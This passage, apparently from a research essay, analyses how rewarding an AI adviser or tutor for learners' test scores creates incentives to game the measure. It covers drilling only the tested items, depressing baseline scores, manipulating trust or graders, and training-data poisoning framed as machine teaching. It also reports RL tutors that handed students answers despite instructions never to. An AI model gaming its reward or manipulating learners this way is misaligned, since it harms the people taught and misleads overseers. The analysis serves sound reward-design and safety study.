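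Which model is appropriate can depend on its purpose. Elgin points out that physicists model the nucleus of an atom as a liquid drop for some problems and as a rigid shell for others, though the two models are inconsistent. An economist can treat car buyers as perfectly rational because their quirks cancel out in the total, but a psychologist who wants to know why teenage boys like flashy cars can't, because those quirks are what she is studying. Cope and McBurney's formula has no term for purpose. If someone needs the gas law only at low pressure, her failures at high pressure still count against her unless whoever specifies $p$ limits the topic to low pressures.

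The hospital would also have to write down $p$. If the topic is five-year survival under each treatment, an adviser could score very well without mentioning that one treatment often leaves people in pain. If the hospital adds pain to the topic, the adviser may not be able to teach it fully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which only someone who has lived with chronic pain can acquire the concept of it. On a related view, other people can acquire the concept but not grasp it adequately. The hospital may be tempted to test how often pain occurs instead, because that is much easier to put in a quiz.

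Each way of writing the topic reflects a judgement about what should matter in the patient's choice, much like the valet's judgement about what to teach the billionaire. The hospital could let the patient choose the topic, but she would need to know a fair amount about both treatments to choose well, and she would be learning that from the adviser.

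## How well do tests on people measure understanding?

Once the hospital has chosen a topic, it still has to find out how well the patient understands it. Armstrong called this very subtle. One reader of his 2019 argument wasn't persuaded, because teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Teachers ask students how much they have learned, set tests, mark homework and get students to predict the results of experiments. Researchers have compared several of these methods and found that they often give different results about who has learned what.

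### Asking people whether they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote detailed explanations of how these things work and rated their understanding again, consistently giving lower ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists may be prone to it too.

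Mills and Keil (2004) point out in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. The hospital could therefore put some trust in a patient who says she knows when to take her tablets, and less in one who says she understands how they work. It could also ask a patient to explain the treatment before she rates her understanding. That should make her rating more accurate if the explanation is her own, but an adviser could have rehearsed it with her.

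Sometimes people give higher ratings when they have understood less. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) studied 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In one room, the instructor lectured and solved the sample problems as smoothly as possible. In the other, students tried the same problems in small groups before the instructor showed them the same solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class.

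After each class, the students rated how much they had learned and took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions. They scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test in the active classes than in the lectures, enough to lift an average student to about the 68th percentile. But they rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower in the active classes, so rewarding an AI tutor for those ratings would have trained it to lecture.

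The students seem to have judged their learning by how smoothly the class went. Those who thought the instructor taught effectively, mostly meaning that he was clear, organised and easy to follow, felt they had learned about half a standard deviation more. Once Deslauriers and colleagues controlled for this, the teaching method made no significant difference to how much students felt they had learned. In interviews, 15 of 17 students called the active classes disjointed. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately, so a patient who is new to medicine may be especially bad at it.

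The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in "The Seductions of Clarity" that people treat a feeling of clarity as a sign that they have looked into a matter for long enough. Someone who can produce that feeling can get them to stop asking questions before they find the flaws. Warnings may help a little. When an instructor spent 20 minutes early in another course explaining that fluency can mislead, over 65 per cent of the students later reported feeling better about active learning. This doesn't show that they became better at telling when they had learned something.

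### Writing a good test

Tests avoid this problem, but a common kind of test can also miss a lack of understanding. Physics teachers found that many students who could solve standard problems still held mistaken ideas about motion. In 1992 David Hestenes and two colleagues published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test that needs hardly any calculation and uses common misconceptions as the wrong answers. In one question, a truck collides with a small car. Many students answer that the truck exerts the greater force, even if they can recite Newton's law that the two forces are equal.

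Richard Hake used such tests to compare physics courses. The simplest comparison uses the learning gain, which is the score after teaching minus the score before, but this disadvantages classes that start with high scores. Hake therefore used the normalised gain, which divides the learning gain by the improvement that was possible:

$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{\text{maximum} - \text{before}}$$

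The Harvard students began at about 24 out of 30 on the inventory. Normalised gain is the improvement in a class's average score divided by the largest improvement possible, so a class that went from 24 to 27 would have a gain of 0.5, as would one that went from 10 to 20. In Hake's 1998 survey of more than 6,000 students, traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, against 0.48 for courses in which students worked actively on problems and got immediate feedback. Hake didn't assign students to courses at random, but the Harvard experiment used random assignment, and its results also favoured active teaching.

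The inventory is good evidence for the reader's reply. With enough research into how people go wrong, a teacher can write a test that separates students who grasp an idea from those who have only learned a procedure. Researchers call a test valid for a particular use if there is good evidence for the conclusions people draw from its scores. A quiz on survival rates could be a valid test of whether the patient remembers them but a poor test of whether she can weigh them against the side effects.

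A test can also lose validity for reasons unrelated to its subject. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) wanted to measure how well programmers learn an unfamiliar Python library when an AI helps them, and they tried five versions of their quiz. In the first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter still did, and some used it on the quiz itself. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another platform, where they could record participants' screens. Recordings from one pilot showed participants scrolling between questions and working out answers from code printed elsewhere in the quiz, so Shen and Tamkin spread the questions over several pages.

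### New problems and later tests

People can answer familiar questions from memory without understanding the material. Teachers try to rule this out with a transfer test, which uses problems that differ from the ones they taught. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial that used such a test with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. Some pupils got help from human tutors, and others from LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, whose messages were supervised by human tutors. The LearnLM group was 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a novel problem than the group with human tutors. The trial was exploratory, and the supervision makes it hard to tell how LearnLM would have done alone.

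How much a transfer test shows depends on how new its problems are. If the adviser has already taken her through the case of a patient five years older, the hospital's question about one ten years older may only require her to repeat a pattern. At the other extreme, a school can use a general achievement test that covers far more than any tutor's lessons. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where the AI tutor Khanmigo coached pupils in mathematics instead of giving them answers. The pupils gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Coaching pupils for such a broad test is harder, but the test also measures less of what any one lesson taught them.

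A test straight after a lesson can't show how much the learner will retain. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates performance, what someone can do during practice, from learning, which must last after a delay and hold under changed conditions. Fan compares what a person can do without the AI tool before and after a period of use, and includes both retention and transfer. Barcaui's trial, one of those Fan reviews, involved 120 people and a surprise test after 45 days. Those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

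Delayed tests are inconvenient for developers because the reward arrives weeks after the conversation being rewarded. Whether a delayed test is suitable also depends on when the person needs the understanding. A patient having an operation next week needs to understand her choice before then, and it matters much less whether she could pass a quiz in 45 days. For a patient who will manage a chronic illness at home, the later test is the right one.

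### Taking the help away

Teachers also judge students by their homework, which is much less informative now that an AI can do it. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a field experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was conceptually very similar to one of the practice problems.

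The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbooks. Others could also use "GPT Base", a plain chat interface to GPT-4. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but gave it correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers. The table gives the estimated average scores as percentages.

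| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The practice scores overstated how much pupils learned with GPT Tutor. Pupils who used it scored more than twice as high in practice as those who had no AI, but only about as well on the exam. The GPT Base pupils scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than those who had no AI, a fall of 17 per cent. GPT Base was right only about half the time when asked for an answer, but Bastani and colleagues think its errors mattered less than the pupils' habit of using it as a crutch.

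The pupils who had used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam. The pupils' own reports would therefore have roughly agreed with their practice scores, but both were too favourable.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar gap among professionals. In their main study, 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with the new library, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone with the assistant finished the second task, but 4 of the 26 without it did not. On the 27-point quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. (Shen and Tamkin report this as 17 per cent, though it is nearer 15 per cent of the marks.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because the programmers without AI had made more errors and had to fix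 them.

How people used the assistant seems to matter a great deal. Four programmers just had it write the code and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose how to work, so the figures prove little about cause. But they illustrate why finished work is weak evidence of understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, likewise argues that two programmers can submit the same AI-assisted work and differ in the skill they have acquired.

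A test taken without help still measures more than understanding. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave people recruited online a dozen fraction problems. One group could use GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning for three final problems. That group solved 57 per cent of the final problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

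That first comparison was probably unfair. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass this filter by copying its answers. In a second experiment they filtered people with a test before the AI was available, and the gap narrowed, with scores of 71 per cent against 77. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant overall, though people who said they had used GPT-5 mainly to get answers skipped more. Participants faced no penalty for wrong answers and earned nothing for right ones, so some of the lost marks may reflect impatience. A tutor could presumably raise such a score by encouraging people to try harder.

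Results also depend on what the test asks about. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) had computing students write short programs in C with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search, and analysed the results for 55 of them. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the programs (89 per cent to 69) but lower on ten questions about the work, both immediately (41 per cent to 53) and after 48 hours (39 to 52). But some of those questions were about details of the submitted programs, and someone who didn't write a program will remember less about it even if she understands the language equally well. The later test also used the same questions, so the first one may have helped both groups remember the material.

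Help from an AI can increase what people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students who had used AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test, and the gain lasted at least a week. According to Fan, the gain was concentrated among students who had asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. Fan concludes that AI reliably improves assisted work, while its effects on unaided ability range from clearly negative to clearly positive. The effects on unaided ability seem to depend on how much of the thinking the learner does, though no trial in the review randomly assigned how much that was.

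A practice score can therefore rise whether learning goes up or down. Testers call it score inflation when scores rise without a matching rise in what they are supposed to measure. Fan describes data from 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform, where unsupervised scores rose after ChatGPT's release while results on supervised retention tests got worse. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) reports on a working paper that tracked 26,811 Chinese pupils over 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18 per cent, and their closed-book exam scores fell by 20 per cent.

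### Predicting what will happen

A commenter on Armstrong's argument suggested testing people's understanding by how well they can predict. Researchers who study explanations of AI systems use a test of this kind to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict what a system will do. For example, the hospital might ask the patient what its adviser would recommend to someone with a weaker heart.

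In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used simulatability to compare five methods of explaining a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. Participants predicted the classifier's outputs before and after they saw explanations. The test cases differed from the explained ones, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced cases the classifier got right with cases it got wrong. Otherwise participants could have done well by working out the correct category themselves and assuming the classifier would choose it too. Only a few combinations of method and task clearly improved predictions. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them, much as the Harvard students' ratings did not track their test scores.

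Three years later Yanda Chen and colleagues tested language models that explain their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Chen and colleagues found that the models' further answers often did not match such expectations, and that more plausible explanations did not make a match more likely. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the low rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the finding about plausibility is another reason not to rely on people's impressions.

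Simulatability is best suited to measuring how well people understand the AI system itself. A patient who has noticed that the adviser always recommends surgery can predict its advice perfectly while knowing nothing about surgery. Rewarding simulatability might also produce a cruder adviser, because a crude adviser is easier to predict. Developers could ask the patient to predict medical outcomes instead, but that would be a transfer test.

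The commenter thought that testing people's predictions might deal with false understanding, but that an AI that exploits people's competing motives would be a harder problem. For example, an adviser could change the patient's choice by repeatedly drawing her attention to her fear of anaesthetics, without making any of her predictions worse.

### How far the teachers' reply holds

The table sets out how each measure could mislead the hospital.

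| Measure | What it captures | How it can rise without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | How well the person feels she understands | Fluent delivery, or an explanation she has rehearsed |
| Quiz on the lesson | Recall of particular points | Memorised answers, or clues in other questions |
| Concept test, such as the Force Concept Inventory | Whether she prefers the right idea to common mistakes | Learning which answers to avoid |
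| Learning gain | The change in her test score | Coaching for the second test, or a careless attempt at the first |
| Transfer test | Use of what she knows on new problems | Practice on predictable kinds of "new" problem |
| Delayed test | What she retains | Revision of the likely questions just beforehand |
| Work done with help | What she and the AI can do together | The AI does more of the work |
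| Work done without help | What she can do alone, if she tries | Coaching, secret help or extra effort |
| Simulatability | How well she can predict a system | A system that is easy to predict |

The reader's reply is largely right for ordinary teaching. A teacher who uses well-researched questions and new problems, and who tests students again later in a supervised room, can find out a good deal about what they understand. As a further precaution, Deslauriers and colleagues didn't let their instructors see the tests, and the test writer worked from a list of learning objectives without seeing the course materials. The instructors therefore couldn't aim their classes at particular questions.

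Training an AI on the scores removes this protection. Suppose 40 points matter to the patient's choice, the adviser has time to teach her 20 of them, and the hospital's quiz always covers the same ten. If the adviser spreads its teaching evenly, it will cover about five of those ten, so she will score about 50 per cent (ignoring lucky guesses), which is also the share of the 40 points that she knows. If it teaches only the ten points on the quiz and spends the rest of the time repeating them, she will score 100 per cent but learn only ten points instead of 20.

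The adviser doesn't need to see the quiz for this to happen, because training favours whatever kinds of reply are followed by high scores. If the hospital instead drew ten questions at random from all 40 points each time, as Armstrong's exam draws from its list, this shortcut would stop working. The adviser would still have an incentive to teach the points that were quickest to learn, which may not be the ones that matter most to her.

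Evidence that a test is valid may also stop applying once an adviser is trained on the test. Shen and Tamkin checked that each question on their quiz correlated with the overall score. Such correlations exist because people who learn a subject in the usual way and know one part of it tend to know the others. An adviser trained on the quiz could teach only the tested parts, and a correct answer would then be much weaker evidence that the person knows the rest of the subject.

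Human teachers sometimes teach to the test too, especially if their pay depends on it. But a teacher sees a few classes a year and usually cares about more than the results, while a training algorithm can compare a vast number of conversations and uses only the score. The trials that compared work with and without AI found gaps between practice and test scores, but the researchers used existing models and did not train them on the exam or quiz results. We therefore can't tell from these trials how well the tests would measure understanding if a model were trained to raise the scores.

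## When does a reward for understanding give an AI reasons to do something other than teach?

Without training an adviser, the hospital can find out which behaviours its quiz would reward. It has to list what the reward depends on, then check which of those things the adviser can change.

### What the reward depends on

Let $w$ be the facts about the two treatments, $h_0$ the patient's state of mind before the conversation and $h_1$ her state of mind afterwards. Her state of mind includes what she believes, how far she trusts the adviser, how hard she tries and what interests her. The adviser's message $m$, meaning everything it says in the half hour, helps to turn $h_0$ into $h_1$. A grader compares her answers to the questions $q$ with the facts and gives a mark $S$. If the reward is her learning gain, then

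$$R = S(q, h_1, w) - S(q, h_0, w)$$

The hospital wants the adviser to raise $R$ by improving her beliefs about the treatments. But the message can also change other parts of $h_1$ and, depending on how the hospital runs the quiz, may affect $q$, $h_0$ or the grader.

| Route to a higher reward | Example | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | The adviser explains how the survival figures compare | Nothing, since this is what the hospital wants |
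| Supplying answers | It tells her what to write for question four | Keeping the questions from the adviser, and asking about new cases |
| Drilling only what is tested | It repeats three figures and skips the rest | Drawing questions at random from the whole topic |
| Influencing which questions are asked | It persuades her to leave side effects off her list of topics | Fixing the questions without the adviser's involvement |
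| Lowering the starting score | It confuses her before the first quiz | Giving the first quiz before any contact |
| Changing her trust, effort or interests | It gets her to try harder on the second quiz | Little, though paying her for right answers on both quizzes would help with effort |
| Influencing the grader | It teaches her to write vague answers that sound expert | A fixed answer key |

Human teachers have done some of these things. *Teacher Incentives* (2010) describes a programme in Kenya that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam results. Scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated ones. Teachers didn't come to school more often or set more homework, but they held more test preparation sessions. *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt found signs of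 cheating by teachers or administrators, such as changing pupils' answers, in 3 to 5 per cent of the elementary classrooms in their Chicago sample. They also found that fairly small changes in incentives affected the amount of cheating.

Jacob and Levitt detected cheating partly by looking at the following year's scores. Pupils in a cheating classroom tend to make an unusually large gain one year and an unusually small one the next, because the inflated score becomes the starting point for the second gain.

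The starting score can also cause trouble for the hospital, even if the patient takes the first quiz before meeting the adviser. Suppose she scores 3 out of 10 before her first visit and 8 after it. If she has forgotten what she learned by the second visit, she starts at 3 again and can gain another five points, so the adviser's two rewards add up to 10. If she remembers everything, she starts at 8 and can gain only two more, so the rewards add up to 7. An adviser trained on the sum would get more reward from lessons that patients forget. The hospital could prevent this by rewarding the change from the first quiz to the last.

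An AI has an incentive to give forgettable lessons only if training credits its actions at the first visit with the reward it earns at the second. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes a related point about recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. Such a system can't get a user addicted in one step, but one trained to maximise engagement over many steps has more opportunities to do so.

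Trust and effort are harder to deal with, because good teachers change them too. A patient who trusts her adviser takes in more in half an hour, which is fine if the adviser deserves her trust. But her quiz score would rise in the same way if she had stopped questioning what she was told, and that would harm her later, when the adviser was wrong about something.

If a human grader reads the conversation, the adviser can persuade the grader as well as the patient, which gives it another way to earn the reward without teaching. Protecting the marking software from interference wouldn't prevent this, because the adviser would be influencing the grader's beliefs.

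### Ten facts and three questions

Drilling is the easiest of these routes to quantify. Suppose a topic consists of ten equally important facts, the patient initially knows none of them, and each takes one unit of effort to teach. The quiz always covers the same three. An adviser that drills those three earns the full reward with three units of effort, and the patient knows 30 per cent of the topic. Teaching all ten earns the same reward but takes ten units.

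Now suppose the hospital quizzes each patient on three of the ten facts, drawn at random after the conversation. A patient who knows only three facts can expect a score of 30 per cent, which equals the share of the facts she knows, and has a 1 in 120 chance of full marks. Every fact the adviser teaches adds ten percentage points to her expected score. A single quiz is a noisy measure of one patient's knowledge, but training averages over many patients.

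Random questions aren't always better, though. The patient's time is valuable, so the developers might subtract a penalty for each fact the adviser teaches. If full marks count as 1 and the penalty is 0.2, each tested fact on the fixed quiz is worth 1/3, so the adviser teaches only those three. With the random quiz, each fact is worth only 1/10, so the adviser does best by teaching nothing. If the penalty is 0.05, the adviser teaches all ten facts with the random quiz and still teaches three with the fixed one.

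Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, found the same pattern in schools and compared it to policing. When there are few police, announcing where they are at least stops speeding on those roads. When there are many, or the fine is high, keeping their locations secret works better because drivers slow down everywhere. Likewise, pupils who find learning hard learn more if they know what the exam will cover. In the hospital example, giving the quiz more weight is equivalent to raising the fine. If full marks counted for 3 instead of 1, each fact in the random quiz would be worth 0.3, and the adviser would still gain by teaching all ten with a penalty of 0.2. A fixed half hour with no penalty also avoids the problem, because the adviser has no reason to stop early.

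Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, recommends varying the format and content of the tests that determine teachers' pay, which makes coaching less worthwhile. He also recommends measuring pupils' achievement with a separate test that has no stakes for teachers. The hospital could similarly keep a second quiz whose results are never used in training. In the fixed-quiz example, a second quiz on all ten facts would show that the patient knew only three.

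### A path through the person

Even if all the unwanted routes were closed, the adviser would still earn its reward by changing the patient's mind. Researchers can state this precisely with a causal influence diagram, a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows run from causes to effects. It has nodes for the system's decision, its reward (often called its utility), and whatever else matters. In the hospital's diagram, arrows run from the adviser's message to the patient's state afterwards, from that state to her answers, and from her answers to the reward.

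*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when a system can affect its reward through a variable. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates an earlier version with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results. The lecturer has an incentive to control attendance if the expected results of an in-person lecture would be different with the attendance it would have had online. There is no such incentive for student illness, which also affects attendance, because the lecturer can't influence it.

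In symbols, there is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R_{X(d)} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R \mid o]$$

The right side is the expected reward given $o$, what the system observes before it decides. The left side is the expected reward if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the system's actual decision.

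Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever the numbers are, there can be an instrumental control incentive on $X$ only if the diagram's arrows form a path from the decision through $X$ to the reward. If there is such a path, at least some numbers that fit the diagram produce the incentive.

In the hospital's case, the adviser has an incentive to control the patient's state under both quizzes. With the fixed quiz, the adviser drills three facts and the patient scores 1. If her state were what it would have been had the adviser kept silent, she would score 0. The incentive exists because these two scores differ. With the random quiz and no penalty, the adviser teaches all ten facts, and the scores are again 1 and 0.

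The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish good teaching from drilling. It shows that the reward favours steering, since the adviser's choice of words earns reward through the mental state it produces. Whether the steering is also manipulation depends on what manipulation is, which no node in the diagram represents.

This result is hard to avoid, even with a good quiz. If the reward rises when this patient understands more, and the adviser can help her understand more, then a path runs from its message through her mind to its reward. An adviser without this incentive couldn't teach her anything. Her case differs from Everitt and colleagues' example of a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. That system may gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, because emotional users can be easier to predict. But it could do its job without changing anyone's opinions, so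 its designers can look for an objective that removes the path through opinions. The adviser's job is to change what the patient believes, so its designers can at most remove some of the paths through her mind.

The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is. With random questions and a penalty of 0.2 per fact, the best policy is to say nothing, yet under the definition there is still an incentive to control the patient's knowledge, because she would score higher if she knew the facts. The diagram also leaves out side effects. Drilling her on survival rates may frighten her, but if her fear doesn't affect her score, the diagram shows no incentive to frighten her.

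The choice of nodes also matters, because a single node for the patient's state hides the difference between her knowledge and her trust. Splitting that node into knowledge, trust, effort and interests would show a separate path through each of these that affects her answers. Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which nodes are right, and that a person's beliefs are hard to separate from her preferences.

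*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) offers definitions that also specify the direction of influence. They compare how a person's preferences develop under the system's policy with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. A setup contains an incentive to influence her towards certain preferences if she would most likely end up with them under every optimal policy, but not if left alone. Suppose the patient, left alone, would come to care most about avoiding long-term pain, but every optimal adviser would most likely leave her caring most about survival rates, perhaps because people learn about what they care about and the quiz is about survival. The setup then contains an incentive to change what she wants from her treatment.

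### Teaching and sabotage as the same problem

The control incentive applies to both good and bad influence, and research on machine teaching shows how similar the two can be mathematically. An ordinary machine learning program works out a rule from the examples it receives, while in machine teaching, a teacher that already knows the rule looks for the examples that will best convey it.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) give a simple case in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*. A learner has to find the point between 0 and 1 at which the correct label changes from "no" to "yes". To locate that point to within 0.001, the learner needs around 1,000 randomly chosen examples, or around 10 if it can choose which examples to ask about. A teacher who already knows the point needs to show the learner only two examples, placed close together on either side of it.

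Finding the best lesson involves one optimisation inside another. The learner picks the rule $\hat\theta$ that best fits its examples $D$, and the teacher picks $D$ with this in mind:

$$\min_{D} \; \text{Risk}(\hat\theta(D)) + \text{Cost}(D)$$

The risk measures how far the learner ends up from the teacher's target, and the cost might be the number of examples.

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) uses the same kind of optimisation to find the best way to sabotage a learner by tampering with its data, with the attacker as the teacher and the victim as the student. The attacker minimises both the risk, now defined as the distance from the rule the attacker wants the victim to learn, and the amount of tampering.

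In one experiment, Mei and Zhu used the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen, from 1900 to 2000. A line fitted to the real figures slopes downwards by about a tenth of a day per year, which indicates warming. They calculated the smallest changes to the data that would make the line flat. When they measured the changes by the sum of their squares, the best attack altered every year's figure a little. Using the sum of their absolute sizes instead, the best attack made one large change, to the last year only. In another experiment, they altered data on emails so that a spam filter would learn to ignore the word "credit".

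A teacher with a good target may also do best by giving false examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line through the origin but shrinks its estimate towards zero. Suppose the true slope is 1, and the learner estimates $xy/(x^2+1)$ from a single example $(x,y)$. The true example $(1,1)$ gives an estimate of 1/2, while the false example $(1,2)$ gives the correct slope of 1. An honest teacher could get very close with a true example further from the origin, since $(10,10)$ gives about 0.99, but a reward that depended only on the final estimate would still slightly favour the false example. Zhu and colleagues remark that a lying teacher may raise ethical questions in education.

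This supports part of Armstrong's second claim, that rewarding even a correct measure of understanding rewards manipulation. Someone who optimises a lesson for its effect on the learner is solving the same kind of problem as someone who optimises an attack. Whether the teacher avoids the attacker's techniques depends on the target, the cost term and the rules about which examples are allowed, not on the form of the problem.

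Teaching and manipulation can share the same mathematics and still differ, because the equations leave out much of what people might consider when they judge an influence. For example, Mei and Zhu's attacker prefers small changes because they are harder to detect, while a teacher prefers short lessons because they save the student's time, but the formula represents both preferences as a penalty. The formula also assumes a learner that doesn't know anyone has chosen its examples. In other models that Zhu and colleagues discuss, the student learns faster because it knows it has a teacher, whereas a victim who knew about an attack would try to resist it.

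The equivalence also shows how much depends on the target. Mei and Zhu's attacker can specify exactly what the victim should learn, but the hospital has only its quiz. Zhu and colleagues allow for this by letting the risk be the learner's error on a set of test questions instead of the distance from a known rule. The best lesson is then the one that produces the lowest error on those questions, so if they test only three known facts, the best lesson is to drill the learner on those facts.

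### From an incentive to a habit

An adviser won't necessarily learn the behavior that earns the most reward, since a trained policy is rarely the best possible one. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system may never act on an incentive, for reasons that include limited data, too little training and limited capacity. Training can also settle on a policy that earns more than all similar policies but less than a very different one.

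Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows exactly how the learner learns, which they call a strong assumption. No AI adviser knows a patient that well, but it may not need to. Zhu and colleagues describe teachers who treat the student as a black box, trying out lessons and observing only how well each one worked. Training an adviser on quiz results works in much the same way.

But training can only reinforce what the adviser has tried. In 20,000 training conversations, a kind of reply that occurs once in 1,000 will turn up about 20 times, while one that occurs once in 10 million has about a 0.2 per cent chance of turning up at all. Drilling is easy to find, because any adviser will repeat some points more than others, and repeating the tested ones raises the reward a little each time. Confusing the patient before the first quiz is harder to find, because the adviser has to try it in the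 same conversation as a second step, clearing up the confusion before the second quiz, for the reward to rise.

A more capable adviser may find such combinations sooner. An adviser built on a language model has also already learned from text that contains plenty of coaching, flattery and persuasion. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can therefore pick up manipulative behaviour by imitating people.

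They also mention a test that could help show what a system has learned. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would have ended up with a different policy if its actions had different effects. The hospital could apply this idea by training two copies of its adviser that differ only in which three facts their quizzes cover. If each copy concentrates on the three facts in its own quiz, training has taught it to teach to the quiz. If both copies teach all ten facts about equally, the incentive to drill the quizzed facts remains, but neither copy has learned to act on it.

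## What did AI tutors learn when they were rewarded for students' test results?

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train language models as mathematics tutors, rewarding them for a student's test results. The student is usually another language model, because training takes thousands of conversations and using human learners would be slow and expensive. The main shortcut these tutors have learned is solution handover, in which the tutor gives the student the answer, or leaves only trivial work, instead of teaching.

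### Rewarding right answers

In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on problems from a set of 10,000. The tutor and the student were both small open models. Alone, the tutor (Qwen2.5-7B) could solve about 66 per cent of the problems and the student (Llama-3.1-8B) about 25 per cent. Training changed only the tutor. The two models discussed a problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then attempted the same problem eight times with the conversation still in view. The share of right answers, called the solve rate, was the main part of the tutor's reward.

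Another model judged each conversation four times, twice for whether the tutor had revealed too much and twice for whether its style was suitable. If any of the four judgements was unfavourable, the tutor lost a fixed penalty, $\lambda$. Apart from some small rewards for formatting, its reward was

$$r = \text{solve rate} - \lambda \cdot [\text{any judgement is unfavourable}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table shows how much each tutor raised the student's solve rate on 500 new problems, and how often it handed over the solution according to a judge from a different family of models.

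| Tutor | Rise in solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues with handover |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained, λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained, λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained, λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| Trained, λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| Trained, λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

When the tutor was rewarded only for the student's solve rate, training tripled the student's improvement. But the trained tutor gave away the solution in nine out of ten dialogues, up from under a third before training, despite instructions never to reveal the answer. Its teaching quality, as scored by a separate model, fell from −0.2 to −2.8. The student finished with a solve rate of roughly 61 per cent, close to the tutor's own 66 per cent, as one would expect if the tutor was mostly passing on its own answers.

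The penalty creates a trade-off. The tutor trained with λ = 1.5 raised the solve rate by 15 points less than the one trained without a penalty. If we take that difference as what a tutor gains by handing over the answer, handover lowers its reward once the average penalty for it exceeds 0.15. For that to happen, the judges would have to reject more than 30 per cent of handovers at λ = 0.5, or more than 10 per cent at λ = 1.5, assuming they never reject good teaching. Handover didn't fall steadily as the penalty rose, so the smaller differences in the table probably mean little. Rewarding only the judges' approval doesn't work well either. A related version of the tutor trained that way handed over the solution in 3.4 per cent of dialogues, but raised the solve rate by just 7.6 points, less than the untrained tutor did.

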